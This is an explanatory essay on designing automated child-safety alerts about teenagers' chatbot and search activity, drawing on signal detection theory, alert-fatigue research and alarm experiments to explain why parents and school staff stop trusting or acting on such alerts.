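# Designing automated safety alerts that parents and teachers keep trusting and acting on

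## What an alert asks of a parent or teacher

A child-safety alert is a message from an automated system telling an adult responsible for a child that something may need attention. Schools receive such alerts from software that scans pupils' accounts, and parents increasingly get them from consumer products. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced alerts for parents whose teenagers use ChatGPT. In February 2026, Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) announced alerts about suicide and self-harm searches on Instagram, and in July its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) extended them to conversations with Meta's chatbot. Schenck and AssembleDebug reported in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (2026) that by November Google appeared to be building similar alerts for its own chatbot.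 Most recipients are non-technical overseers: parents, guardians, teachers and other school employees who must act on an alert without knowing how the system behind it works. Whether they keep acting on alerts may depend on how designers word them, how often they send them and how much they include.

One of these alerts arrived by email on 28 August 2026. Testers for Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, had opened a ChatGPT account for a fictional 13-year-old and linked it to a parent's account. The email gave the child's name and reported a recent prompt that "may be related to suicide or self-harm". It did not include the conversation or say when it took place, and Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* criticises the missing time. OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* limits notifications to a brief description of the type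 of concern and, where available, support resources. OpenAI will not release the transcript to a parent who asks for it afterwards.

If a real parent had received the email at work at 3:40 p.m., with her daughter somewhere on the way home from school, she would have had to work out whether it was true. Her daughter might have written that she wanted to die, or she might have asked about Ophelia for an English essay. The parent would also have had to judge how urgent the alert was, since "recently" could mean ten minutes ago or yesterday. Then she would have had to decide what to say to her daughter, who would now learn that the chatbot's maker had written to her mother.

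Disaster researchers have found that the public asks much the same questions. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) draws on decades of research into floods, hurricanes and chemical spills to describe how people get from a warning to an action. People ask whether the threat is real, whether they need to act, what they can do, which option is best, and whether they have to do it now. Anyone who cannot clearly answer one of these questions tends to look for more information, and an ambiguous warning can keep people searching until it is too late to act. Lindell and Perry also report that panic is rare and that people respond badly more often because they lack information than because they lack sense.

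That is encouraging for anyone who writes alerts, but a parent's alert is much harder to confirm than a hurricane warning. A family that hears a hurricane warning can turn on the television or see whether the neighbours are packing. A parent with a two-line email has almost no source to check except the child, so trying to confirm the alert is already an intervention.

### From detector to action

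An alert starts with a detector, the software that examines what a child types for signs of danger. Mileti and Peek (2000), writing about nuclear power plant emergencies, put detection first among the three components of a warning system. If the detector misses something, nobody later in the process can make up for it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) tested seven categories of risk and found that hate speech, fraud and malware triggered no parent alerts, even when raters had marked the material as borderline or unacceptable. Some of those missing alerts probably reflect policy rather than error, since OpenAI offers alerts only for self-harm, disordered eating and accounts it closes over violence. A parent who has not read the help page cannot tell whether an alert is missing because of policy or error.

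Somebody must then set the threshold, which is how much evidence is enough to send an alert. Instagram's requires a few searches for suicide or self-harm terms within a short period. A stricter threshold would needlessly frighten fewer parents but miss more children in trouble. Meta concedes that too many unnecessary notifications could make all of them less useful. The share of alerts that point to a real problem, called the positive predictive value, also depends on the base rate, which is how common the problem is among the monitored children. If two of ten alerts concern a child in real danger, the positive predictive value is 20 percent.

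Some companies have a person review flagged material before they alert a parent. Meta's staff check every chat that its detector flags, and OpenAI's trained reviewers look at concerns about self-harm and eating. Review can catch plain mistakes, but it takes time. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported that alerts would probably come hours after the conversation. Review also does not resolve the doubtful cases. Meta alerts the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous, and OpenAI prefers an occasional false alarm to silence. Both policies are defensible, but they leave the hardest judgements to a parent who has not seen the conversation, after a trained reviewer who has seen the flagged material could not settle them.

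*A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, a computer security paper by Cranor, lists what has to go right between a warning and a non-expert's response. The person has to notice the message, pay attention long enough to take it in, understand it, know what to do about it, believe it, care enough to interrupt what they are doing, and be capable of the action. An email can fail at the first step if it lands in a folder that nobody opens. A parent may also understand every word and still not know what to do next, which Cranor treats as a separate failure from not understanding. Other parents may know what to do but be unable to do it. "Many parents simply lack the capacity or digital literacy," a psychologist, Löchner, told the German broadcaster DW about the role that chatbot companies expect parents to play.

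Even the last stage, the action, can fail without the person noticing. Cranor uses the design theorist Don Norman's term "gulf of evaluation" for the difficulty of telling whether an action has worked. Software can confirm that an update was installed, but a parent who asks "are you all right?" and hears "fine" gets no such confirmation. Cranor offered the framework as a checklist, with examples such as browser padlocks and passwords, and called for research to validate it. It can therefore help designers look for failures, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

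Cranor's first advice to designers is to automate any task that software can do better than a person. Instagram partly does this by blocking the searches and directing the teenager to a helpline, but someone still has to go to the child and find out what is wrong.

### The vocabulary of trust and inattention

*Alert fatigue* is the decline in attention and response that follows many alerts, especially when many prove unimportant. A parent whose school app sends notifications about lunch menus, lost jumpers and cake sales will eventually swipe away the message about an absence. Researchers have studied alert fatigue most in hospitals. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, cites a hospital whose intensive care monitors produced 187 warnings per patient per day. According to the primer, most computer-generated alerts in health care deserve to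 be ignored, but clinicians then ignore the critical ones as well. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications, found that many gave no formal definition of the term, and proposed one that combines sensory overload, emotional strain and weaker response.

At least two things can produce that weaker response. One is *habituation*, an automatic process in which a response fades because the stimulus repeats, as when people stop hearing their own refrigerator. It can happen whether or not the stimulus means anything. *Habituation to pain* quotes a scientific definition that excludes fading caused by tired senses or muscles. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) observed users heeding app-permission warnings less and less over three weeks.

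In the *cry-wolf effect*, by contrast, people learn from false alarms to distrust a warning, as when a household takes the battery out of a smoke detector that goes off when someone makes toast. The remedies therefore differ. Vance and colleagues slowed the decline by varying how the warnings looked, but a new look should not restore the trust of a parent who has twice rushed home for nothing, because that parent has learned something true about the system.

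*Trust calibration* is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's reliability. People show trust through *compliance*, which means acting when an alert arrives, and *reliance*, which means assuming that all is well when none does. With a car's fuel light, compliance is pulling into a petrol station when the light comes on, and reliance is never checking the gauge because the light is off. Parents may rely too much on alerts and never find out, because they receive nothing when the system misses a danger. Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* raised the concern in August 2026 that alerts that fail too often or come too late may give parents a false sense of safety.

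*Cognitive load* is the mental effort a task demands relative to what the person has to spare. A text message that a parent could easily deal with while resting may be nearly impossible to deal with during a kitchen fire. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, an interview study of intensive care nurses, one nurse described having no energy left for alarms when working with a fever.

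*Framing* is the choice of wording and emphasis used to present a fact. A butcher can label the same mince "90 percent lean" or "10 percent fat". OpenAI's alert about eating refers to behaviours that "may be associated with disordered eating". A parent would surely read "signs of an eating disorder" differently, though both phrases could describe the same evidence.

*Information density* is how much content one alert carries. Parents in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) wanted more than a keyword. One asked for a summary of what the chat was about and what had triggered the flag, so they could approach the child with the right questions. Experts in the same study feared that constant parental oversight would destroy the openness that might make a chatbot useful to a troubled teenager. Extra detail takes longer to read and also reduces the child's privacy.

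### How parents and teachers differ from professionals

Most research on alarms concerns people who respond to them as part of their job, such as nurses, pilots and the analysts who watch company networks for intruders. The studies reviewed by Michels and colleagues most often sampled nurses, followed by mixed groups of hospital staff, and some were laboratory experiments on students. The professionals have training, procedures, shifts that end and colleagues nearby, and a nurse who doubts a monitor can check the patient. A parent has usually had no preparation for a message about suicide, may get it at midnight, and may have nobody to ask. Teachers are somewhere in between, since they have colleagues nearby during the day but may be teaching a class of thirty when the alert arrives.

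Hospitals have a close parallel to that last situation. Clinicians in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that popped up as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Bad timing, a poor fit with the person's role, time pressure and too much information all contributed to alert fatigue. Teachers would probably respond similarly.

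The effect of a parent's or teacher's personal tie to the child is harder to infer from research on other kinds of alerts. Family ties slow evacuations because, as the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) notes, people are less likely to take protective action until their immediate family is together. For a child-safety alert, reaching the child is most of the protective action, so the same instinct could speed up the response. The tie also makes mistakes more harmful. A nurse can silence a false alarm without damaging a relationship, but a teenager whose parent wrongly demands to know about self-harm may start writing somewhere that isn't monitored.

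A parent may see one alert in several years, while a school employee who handles alerts for hundreds of pupils may see many in a week. Hospital findings about the sheer volume of alerts therefore apply better to schools than to homes. For parents, the closer comparison is probably the tornado warning, which is rare, frightening and sometimes wrong. Parents may still ignore a rare alert, because it reaches a phone that also buzzes about parcels and homework, and Cranor cautions that frequent warnings about minor hazards can lead people to ignore similar warnings about severe ones. A parent's first alert also matters a great deal, because if it is false, the parent has only ever received false alerts.

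### What counts as a good response

Researchers could test how an alert's design affects the response to it by keeping the detector the same and randomly assigning families or schools to alerts that differ in wording, frequency or detail. They would then compare how well recipients of each version respond, both at first and a year later, after some of the alerts have turned out to be wrong.

An alert should be judged mainly by whether parents and teachers respond to it well. A good response is a prompt conversation and professional help (in the worst case, an ambulance) if the child is in danger, or a calm check and then leaving the child alone if the alarm is false. The number of people who open the alert is easiest to count, but it is a weak measure, because a terrifying subject line would raise it at once and might well lower it sharply later.

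Alerts also depend on both the parent and the teenager staying enrolled. Either can unlink their ChatGPT accounts at any time, which ends the alerts. Speaking to Northeastern Global News, the researcher Canca questioned whether any teenager would willingly use a chatbot that might report to their parents. A design that drives teenagers away has failed, even if parents like it. Parents' trust should also match the alerts' accuracy. An experimenter could measure this by asking parents how many alerts in ten they believe are real and comparing their answers with the true figure.

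This list deliberately leaves out acting on every alert. The response should be proportionate to how likely and how serious the danger is. Meta and OpenAI both say that some of their alerts will be false, so a parent who treated every alert as an emergency would sometimes be wrong, and the child would suffer for it. How often to act also depends on how much effort and disruption the action involves. Gently asking "how are things?" takes so little effort that a parent who gets one alert a year should probably do it every time. Confiscating the phone or calling the police needs stronger grounds, and a school that receives fifty alerts a week cannot spend an hour on each.

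Measuring that requires knowing which alerts were real and what the adults then did. The company normally sees only the conversation, and the family sees only what happens afterward. Even simpler figures were missing in August 2026, when Common Sense Media's list of unknowns included how many families had linked their ChatGPT accounts, how long notifications took to reach parents, and how often the system failed to send an alert it should have sent.

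## Why people stop responding to alerts

People often ignore alerts because they have correctly noticed that most of them are false, though sometimes they are just careless. Signal detection theory explains how even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts.

### How a detector trades one error for another

Suppose a detector scores each teenager's messages for signs of danger. Teenagers in danger tend to score higher, but their scores overlap with everyone else's. A girl who types "I can't do this any more" may be thinking about suicide or complaining about her chemistry homework. The designer picks a threshold, and the software sends an alert whenever a score exceeds it. An alert is a hit if the teenager is in danger and a false alarm if she is safe. When the software sends no alert, the result is a miss if the teenager is in danger and a correct rejection if she is safe.

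Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits but also some correct rejections into false alarms. Raising it does the reverse. Only a better detector, with scores that separate the two groups more cleanly, can reduce both errors at once. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes such an adjustment. ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block harmful content because a classifier, the software that rates the text, underestimated its severity, so the company was tuning the thresholds to make protections trigger when they should. That presumably also blocked more harmless content.

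Most designers prefer false alarms to misses. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, call this the fail-safe approach and say it makes most decision aids prone to false alarms. The preference is understandable because a miss may end in a death, while a false alarm usually ends in an awkward conversation. But if false alarms teach people to ignore alerts, a low alert threshold also causes misses, because nobody acts when the system correctly detects danger.

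Engineers can also start from the number of false alarms that people will tolerate. *Evidence of Absence* (2026), about a system that listens for hazards a driver cannot see, sets a limit on the false-alarm rate and then looks for the threshold that catches the most real hazards within it. The rate was a percentage of short stretches of sound, so a 1 percent limit produced 58 false alarms per hour of safe driving, and a 5 percent limit produced 262. These figures are rough because they come from about six minutes of hazard-free recordings, but they show why a false-alarm rate means little unless people know what it is a percentage of. If a chat detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of messages, a safe teenager who sent 100 messages a week would have a 63 percent chance of triggering at least one false alert that week, assuming independent errors.

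### Why most alerts can be false

The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, depends on three numbers:

PPV = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Here *b* is the base rate, *h* is the share of real cases the detector catches, and *f* is the share of safe people it wrongly flags.

Suppose a detector monitors 100,000 teenagers, and 150 of them (0.15 percent) are in real danger in a given week. It catches 90 percent of those 150 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. That produces 135 true alerts and about 999 false ones, so only about 12 percent of the alerts are true. A company could truthfully advertise this detector as 99 percent accurate, because it classifies about 99,000 of the 100,000 teenagers correctly. But nearly all of those are safe teenagers who trigger no alert, and parents and teachers see only the alerts.

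The 0.15 percent, used here only as an illustration, comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It is the estimated share of all ChatGPT users, including adults, whose conversations in a given week contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Such signs don't prove danger, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially. The company compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in cars, where only a small proportion of a sensitive system's alarms will precede a real collision because collisions are so rare.

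If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of safe teenagers and still caught 90 percent of those in danger, 57 percent of its alerts would be true. That would take a better detector. With the original one, the designer could reach 0.1 percent only by raising the threshold, and would lose hits in the process. The simplest version of signal detection theory, which assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, gives the size of the loss. It measures how well a detector separates the groups as

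d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where *z* converts a percentage into a distance along the bell curve. For the original detector, d′ is 1.28 + 2.33 = 3.61. Holding that fixed and cutting *f* to 0.1 percent reduces *h* to about 70 percent. The system would then send 105 true alerts and 100 false ones, so about half would be true, but it would miss 45 teenagers in danger instead of 15.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models systems that flag people for matching a suspicious profile. In the model, a stricter threshold at first misses few additional real cases. Past a certain point, the share of real cases caught falls exponentially, while the positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who are real cases) may level off or rise more slowly for a while. It eventually approaches 100 percent, but by then the system catches almost nobody.

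Changing who is monitored can help more than changing the threshold. If a school used the original detector only for students whom a counsellor already considered at risk, and 5 percent of them were in danger in a given week, 83 percent of the alerts would be true. But the school would receive no alerts about other students.

### What one parent and one school reviewer see

Parents and school staff would experience the original detector very differently. With a 1 percent chance of a false alert each week, a parent of one teenager would get about one false alert every two years. True alerts would average about one per parent every 14 years, but a few families would get most of them, so most parents would only ever see false ones. False alerts would probably be concentrated in some families too, since a teenager who writes horror stories may set off the detector every month.

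Parents may disbelieve an alert or panic, and they can disbelieve it even if they have never received a false alarm. Mileti and Peek describe how people keep reprocessing what they perceive until it fits their own reality. A father whose son was joking at breakfast may decide that the alert must be about a song lyric. Another father, with no earlier alerts to compare it with, may treat the same message as proof that his son is in danger.

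A school reviewer responsible for 2,000 students would get about 20 false alerts a week and two or three true ones. Within a month the reviewer would know fairly well how often the system was wrong, while a parent might never find out. At half an hour each, the false alerts would also take up ten hours of the reviewer's week, and a true alert might have to wait behind several of them.

### When ignoring an alert is rational

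Even a recipient who knows that 12 percent of alerts are true has to decide whether 12 percent is enough to act on. Doctors face the same problem when they are unsure of a diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the usual solution, which compares the expected value of treating a patient who may have a disease with the expected value of not treating. For an alert, let *p* be the probability that it is true, *B* the benefit of acting on a true alert, and *C* the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile on average if

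p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + B)

The ratio of benefit to burden must exceed the ratio of false alerts to true ones, which is 7.4 to 1 for the original detector.

Suppose that searching a teenager's room does 10 units of harm if she is safe and 40 units of good if she is in danger. Searching is then worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 10/50, or 20 percent, so a parent who knew that only 12 percent of alerts were true would be right not to search. Asking her how she is might do 1 unit of harm or 30 units of good, which lowers the threshold to about 3 percent, so the same parent should ask. These numbers are invented, but they show how it can be rational to ignore an alert when deciding on one action but not another. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes a similar difference in medicine, where doctors may treat malaria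 when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

A parent can also talk to the child before acting, much as a doctor can order a test before treating. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the doctor's decision, and testing is the best choice when the probability of disease falls between them. Suppose a teenager in danger seems troubled 70 percent of the time when a parent asks, and a safe teenager seems troubled 20 percent of the time. If the daughter seems troubled, the probability that the alert is true rises from 12 percent to 32 percent, enough to justify the search. If she seems fine, it falls to 5 percent. That is still more than 30 times the base rate, so the parent has good reason to ask again the next day.

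Designers can therefore make responding worthwhile by improving accuracy, which raises *p*, or by changing the wording, which can change *B* and *C*. A message that reads only "your child may be at risk" leaves the parent to work out a response, perhaps a disruptive one such as the search. If the message suggests quietly locking away the household's medicines, doing so does little harm when the alert is false and may save a life when it is true.

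Few parents will calculate any of this. *How do physicians decide to treat* notes that even doctors often weigh such odds intuitively. People also don't always ignore bad warnings. Students in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* kept responding to warnings that gave them no useful information. The formula describes what a well-informed person should do, but a parent who doesn't know *p* has to guess it from experience.

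### How people learn what an alert is worth

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) is the standard account of how trust affects people's use of automated systems. It draws on research with pilots, plant operators and other users, and defines trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. A person's beliefs about the system shape their trust, and their trust shapes what they intend to do. Whether they do it then depends on their circumstances. For example, a teacher may fully trust an alert and still miss it because she is breaking up a fight.

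When trust is poorly calibrated, people either overtrust a system and rely on it where they shouldn't, or distrust a system that could help and reject it. Lee and See also describe two finer qualities of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. A parent whose trust had poor resolution would feel much the same about a detector that was right 12 percent of the time and one right 57 percent of the time. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. In the research they review, factory operators could distrust one faulty controller without losing trust in a similar one beside it. Parents may find that harder, because a company's alerts about eating and about suicide arrive in the same format, and a false alert of one kind may discredit the other.

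Several findings suggest that trust in alerts is easy to lose. A system's worst behaviour influences trust more than its typical behaviour, and people who start with an unreliable system trust it less even after it improves. Small errors with unpredictable results also damaged trust more than a large constant error, but people kept using faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Telling parents in advance that essays about *Hamlet* sometimes trigger alerts might therefore protect trust better than a vague warning that no system is perfect.

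Distrust also sustains itself, because people who distrust a system use it less and see less evidence that might change their minds. A parent who deletes an alert unread will rarely learn whether it was true. Even a parent who acts on an alert may not find out. If half the teenagers in danger convinced their parents that nothing was wrong, parents would count only 6 percent of the original detector's alerts as true when 12 percent actually are, so even sensible parents would trust the system too little.

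Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, which may mean less trust. They recommend showing people the system's past performance and explaining its purpose and how it works. A new service has no record to show, so early trust may depend on its apparent purpose. Parents who believe a company sends alerts to protect itself from lawsuits would trust the alerts less from the start.

The account has two weaknesses. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) reports little research on the psychological processes by which people reach calibrated trust, although it credits Lee and See's model with giving some direction. Much of the evidence for the account comes from people who watched a machine for hours and saw its errors, which is very different from getting one email every two years. I expect the theory to fit a school reviewer much better than a parent.

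Calibration doesn't guarantee a response, either. A perfectly calibrated reviewer who knows that 12 percent of alerts are true may reasonably set most of them aside. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, by Chancey and Handley, proposes that trust explains behaviour only when people face an obvious choice and some risk in depending on the system. An alert presents a parent with such a choice, but a period without alerts usually doesn't, so trust may better explain how parents respond to alerts than how they behave between them.

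### Responding to alerts and relying on silence

Meyer's theory in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* centers on that difference, between compliance with alerts and reliance on silence. Meyer sorts the influences on both into three groups: the task, the person doing it, and what a rational person would do given the odds and the stakes.

A rational person's compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, and their reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct. The original detector is silent about 98,866 teenagers, 15 of whom are in danger, so when a parent hears nothing, the chance that their teenager is in danger is about 1 in 6,600. Without any detector, it was 1 in 667. Silence is therefore evidence of safety, but most of the reassurance comes from the rarity of the danger. The detector doesn't help the 15 teenagers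 it misses, and it may lead their parents to watch them less closely.

Raising the threshold has a side effect that can be seen using Meyer's distinction. With the stricter setting, about half the alerts are true, so people should comply more. But the detector now misses 45 teenagers, and the share of teenagers without an alert whom it has missed triples to about 1 in 2,200. If a company told parents only that its alerts had improved, it would encourage them to feel safer when they received no alert, even though the risk in those cases had risen.

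Researchers dispute how separate compliance and reliance are. In Meyer's analysis, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance, if people reasoned as they should. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley challenged this separation in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), and later experiments also found that false alarms weakened both. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler concluded in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that the two are distinct but not independent. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes them as "somewhat independent".

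The cause of the spillover remains unclear. People may notice false alarms more than misses, but the effect persisted when Wiczorek and colleagues made both equally visible. They suggest that people may fear misses more, and so stop assuming that no alert means no problem as soon as they doubt the system for any reason. Visibility could still matter a great deal at home, where a false alert arrives by email and a miss may stay hidden for months. If so, parents would give up on alerts for being too frequent long before they noticed any misses.

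### Four causes of non-response

Distrust is only one reason people fail to respond to alerts, and a designer who considers no other may choose the wrong remedy. *Tale of Seven Alerts* (2021), about the emergency warnings that authorities send to mobile phones, also describes habituation. People who distrust alerts may switch them off, while habituated people may ignore them without reading them.

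Overload can stop people from acting on an alert even when they have read it and trust it. Lee and See point out that people may intend to act but not have time, or may find that acting takes more effort than it is worth. Others have time and believe the alert but don't know what to do. A parent in that position may read the message five times and search the internet for an hour, but look the same in the company's records as someone who didn't care.

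The pattern of responses can help tell the causes apart. If the cause is distrust, responses should drop after false alerts and recover after true ones. If it is habituation, they should decline with repetition even when every alert is true, and improve when the format changes. If reviewers are overloaded, responses should improve in quiet weeks. If people don't know what to do, they will probably open alerts promptly but not act on them, and respond better when alerts include a clear instruction.

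| Cause | Accuracy | Frequency | Wording | Information density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | The main remedy | Helps if the alerts removed are mostly false | Can state the odds and name common false triggers | Evidence lets people check the alert |
| Habituation | Little direct effect | The main remedy | A varied appearance can slow it | Little effect |
| Overload | Leaves fewer false alerts to investigate | The main remedy for school reviewers | Can show which alerts are urgent | Less text takes less effort |
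| Not knowing what to do | No direct effect | No direct effect | The main remedy, through a specific next step | More guidance helps if people have time to read it |

Wording can reduce distrust more than the table suggests, because it can convey the detector's level of certainty. A company could use both thresholds from the earlier example to label alerts "likely" or "possible" instead of giving them all the same label. About 51 percent of the "likely" alerts would be true, against about 3 percent of the "possible" ones. A reviewer could start with the 205 likely alerts, which would contain 105 of the 135 true ones, before turning to the 929 possible alerts, which would contain the other 30.

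Showing people the evidence behind an alert can also keep them from dismissing it. Wiczorek and Meyer note that when people can check the underlying information, they tend to check doubtful alarms instead of ignoring them. A school reviewer who can read the flagged sentence can check the alert this way, but a parent who receives only a category of concern cannot.

Density is the hardest of the four to set because remedies for different causes conflict. Occupational Health & Safety's *Why Warnings Fail* (2004) reports that users are unlikely to read long messages, but that novices may need more detail than experienced users, who may only need a reminder. Almost every parent is a novice at handling these alerts. Lee and See conclude that the amount of information should fit the time available for the decision. An urgent alert could therefore start with the concern, the time of the conversation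 and one thing to do now, and link to the evidence and longer advice. A school reviewer who reads 23 alerts a week needs the evidence at the top and can do without the advice after the first few alerts.

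## Experiments on false alarms, repeated warnings and warning text

In an experiment, researchers decide which alarms are false. They can change one feature at a time, such as accuracy or wording, and record how people respond. Most participants in the alarm experiments were university students with no professional experience of the task. In that respect they resemble parents more than nurses or pilots do, but they were monitoring imaginary chemical plants and icy roads, not their own children.

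### Answering an alarm that is often wrong

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted them with alarms that used coloured lights and aircraft cockpit sounds. Depending on the condition, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About 90 percent of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate that the alarms were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The rest answered either all the alarms or none.

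Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 percent of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, a person who answers every alarm is right 75 percent of the time. A person who answers a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). In the previous section's example, 12 percent of the detector's alerts are true. A school reviewer who matched that rate would look into 12 of every 100 alerts and, choosing at random, would reach one or two of the 12 teenagers in danger.

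Later experiments suggest that fewer people match their response rate to the share of true alarms than Bliss and colleagues found. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants, who played operators in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an automatic system inspected containers and raised an alarm over suspect ones. Depending on the group, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the alarms were true. The 56 students in the first experiment had no way to check an alarm. By the end, they responded to about 16 percent of alarms when 10 percent were true, and to nearly all of them when 70 or 90 percent were.

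Most individuals had gone to an extreme, although the averages look like matching. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered almost all of them. An average response rate for parents could be just as misleading. If parents respond to half of a company's alerts, every parent may be responding half the time, or half the parents may have stopped responding. The company would need to check each family's record to find out which.

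Ignoring most alarms was reasonable in that experiment, because the students lost as many points for acting on a false alarm as for ignoring a real one. For situations where misses matter most and people cannot check whether an alarm is real, Manzey and colleagues recommend clear, binding orders about what to do at every alarm, like those airlines give pilots for collision-avoidance alerts. Nobody can impose such orders on parents, but every alert could include an instruction to talk to the child that day, however likely the alert is to be false.

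### Letting people check

In the second experiment, 80 students could open a picture of the container's heat distribution, which always showed whether the alarm was true. Checking took about eight seconds, during which the students could not order supplies. Ignoring alarms became very rare. Even when 90 percent of alarms were false, students checked most of them, and nobody in that group ignored nearly all of them. They made the right decision on 98 percent of those alarms.

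To achieve this accuracy, the students did less of their other work. In the three groups with the least accurate alarms, they completed about 61 orders on average, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. They were also more willing to act on an alarm that was probably true than to dismiss one that was probably false, even when the chance of error was the same. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may find a mistake easier to accept if they made it by following the system.

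Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds changed little in a third experiment with 60 students. Adding another task in the fourth experiment, with 60 more students, had a larger effect. Three of the 12 students in the group where only 10 percent of alarms were true ignored more than 90 percent of the alarms. People seem to tolerate a slow check better than having too much else to do.

The second experiment resembles the work of a school reviewer who can read the flagged text and has no competing duties, such as covering a colleague's lessons. But checking always showed the students whether an alarm was true or false. A flagged sentence can remain ambiguous after someone reads it, so access to the evidence would probably help less in a school than it did in the laboratory.

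### False alarms compared with misses

Dixon and colleagues tested whether false alarms also make people trust an alarm's silence less. Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. Over 80 trials of 30 seconds each, the gauge left its safe range 40 times. Eight students had no alarm and eight had a perfect one. Another eight had an alarm that went off all 40 times but also gave 32 false alarms. The last eight had an alarm that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

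When a true alarm sounded, students with the perfect alarm responded in 0.41 seconds on average, and students whose alarm missed failures took 0.37 seconds. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds students with no alarm took to react to the same failures. They still agreed with 93 percent of the true alarms, so they weren't ignoring the system, but they were probably checking the gauge before they answered. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no alarm, even though their alarm had caught every failure.

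False alarms also made the students follow the target less accurately while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Those checks were unnecessary in the experiment, since the gauge was always fine when the alarm was silent. At home, the same reaction might be useful, because a parent who stops trusting the alerts and pays more attention to the child may be more likely to notice something the detector missed.

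Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. In their first experiment, students whose alarms were mostly false relied on the system's silence as much as students with more accurate alarms. Neither result is conclusive, because Dixon and colleagues had only eight people in each group, and Manzey and colleagues had not designed their experiments to look for the effect. There is much stronger evidence that false alarms worsen people's response when an alarm sounds.

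Students whose alarm missed most failures knew this and could see the gauge, a defence that parents lack. As a result, they wrongly accepted the alarm's silence in only 5 percent of the trials where it had missed a failure.

### Stating the odds

Designers could make alerts more accurate, or they could tell people how accurate each one is. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) compared the two approaches in a game about icy roads. In the game, 354 psychology students at the University of Washington decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of virtual money and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent.

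Most students received advice from a computer aid, which the researchers set to recommend salting when the chance of freezing reached 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent. At the 40 percent setting, the aid made 15 recommendations, and 53 percent were false alarms. At the 10 percent setting, it made 56, and 68 percent were false alarms. Half of the advice groups also saw the probability of freezing. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, gives the full results.

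False alarms reduced trust slightly. On a scale from 1 to 6, average trust was 2.33 at the highest false-alarm rate and 2.76 at the lowest. Students followed the advice most closely at the two middle settings. At the setting with the fewest false alarms, they reported the most trust but followed the advice least, perhaps because the aid often failed to recommend salt before a freeze. Parents could therefore tell a company in a survey that they trust its alerts and still disregard its advice.

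Showing the probability raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74 and improved decisions, lowering the average expected cost of a night's decision from $1,052 to $1,002. Perfect use of the information would have lowered it to $920. At the 20 percent setting, students who saw probabilities followed the advice more and made better decisions, but their higher trust could have been due to chance. Moving the aid from the 20 to the 30 percent setting without showing probabilities did not significantly change trust, compliance or decisions.

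LeClerc concludes that stating the probability works better than reducing false alarms. But the comparison was uneven because the change in setting reduced the false-alarm rate only from 64 to 60 percent. A detector that halved its false alarms might do far more. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) quotes the researchers describing false alarms as "a subtle contributing factor" when people disregard weather warnings.

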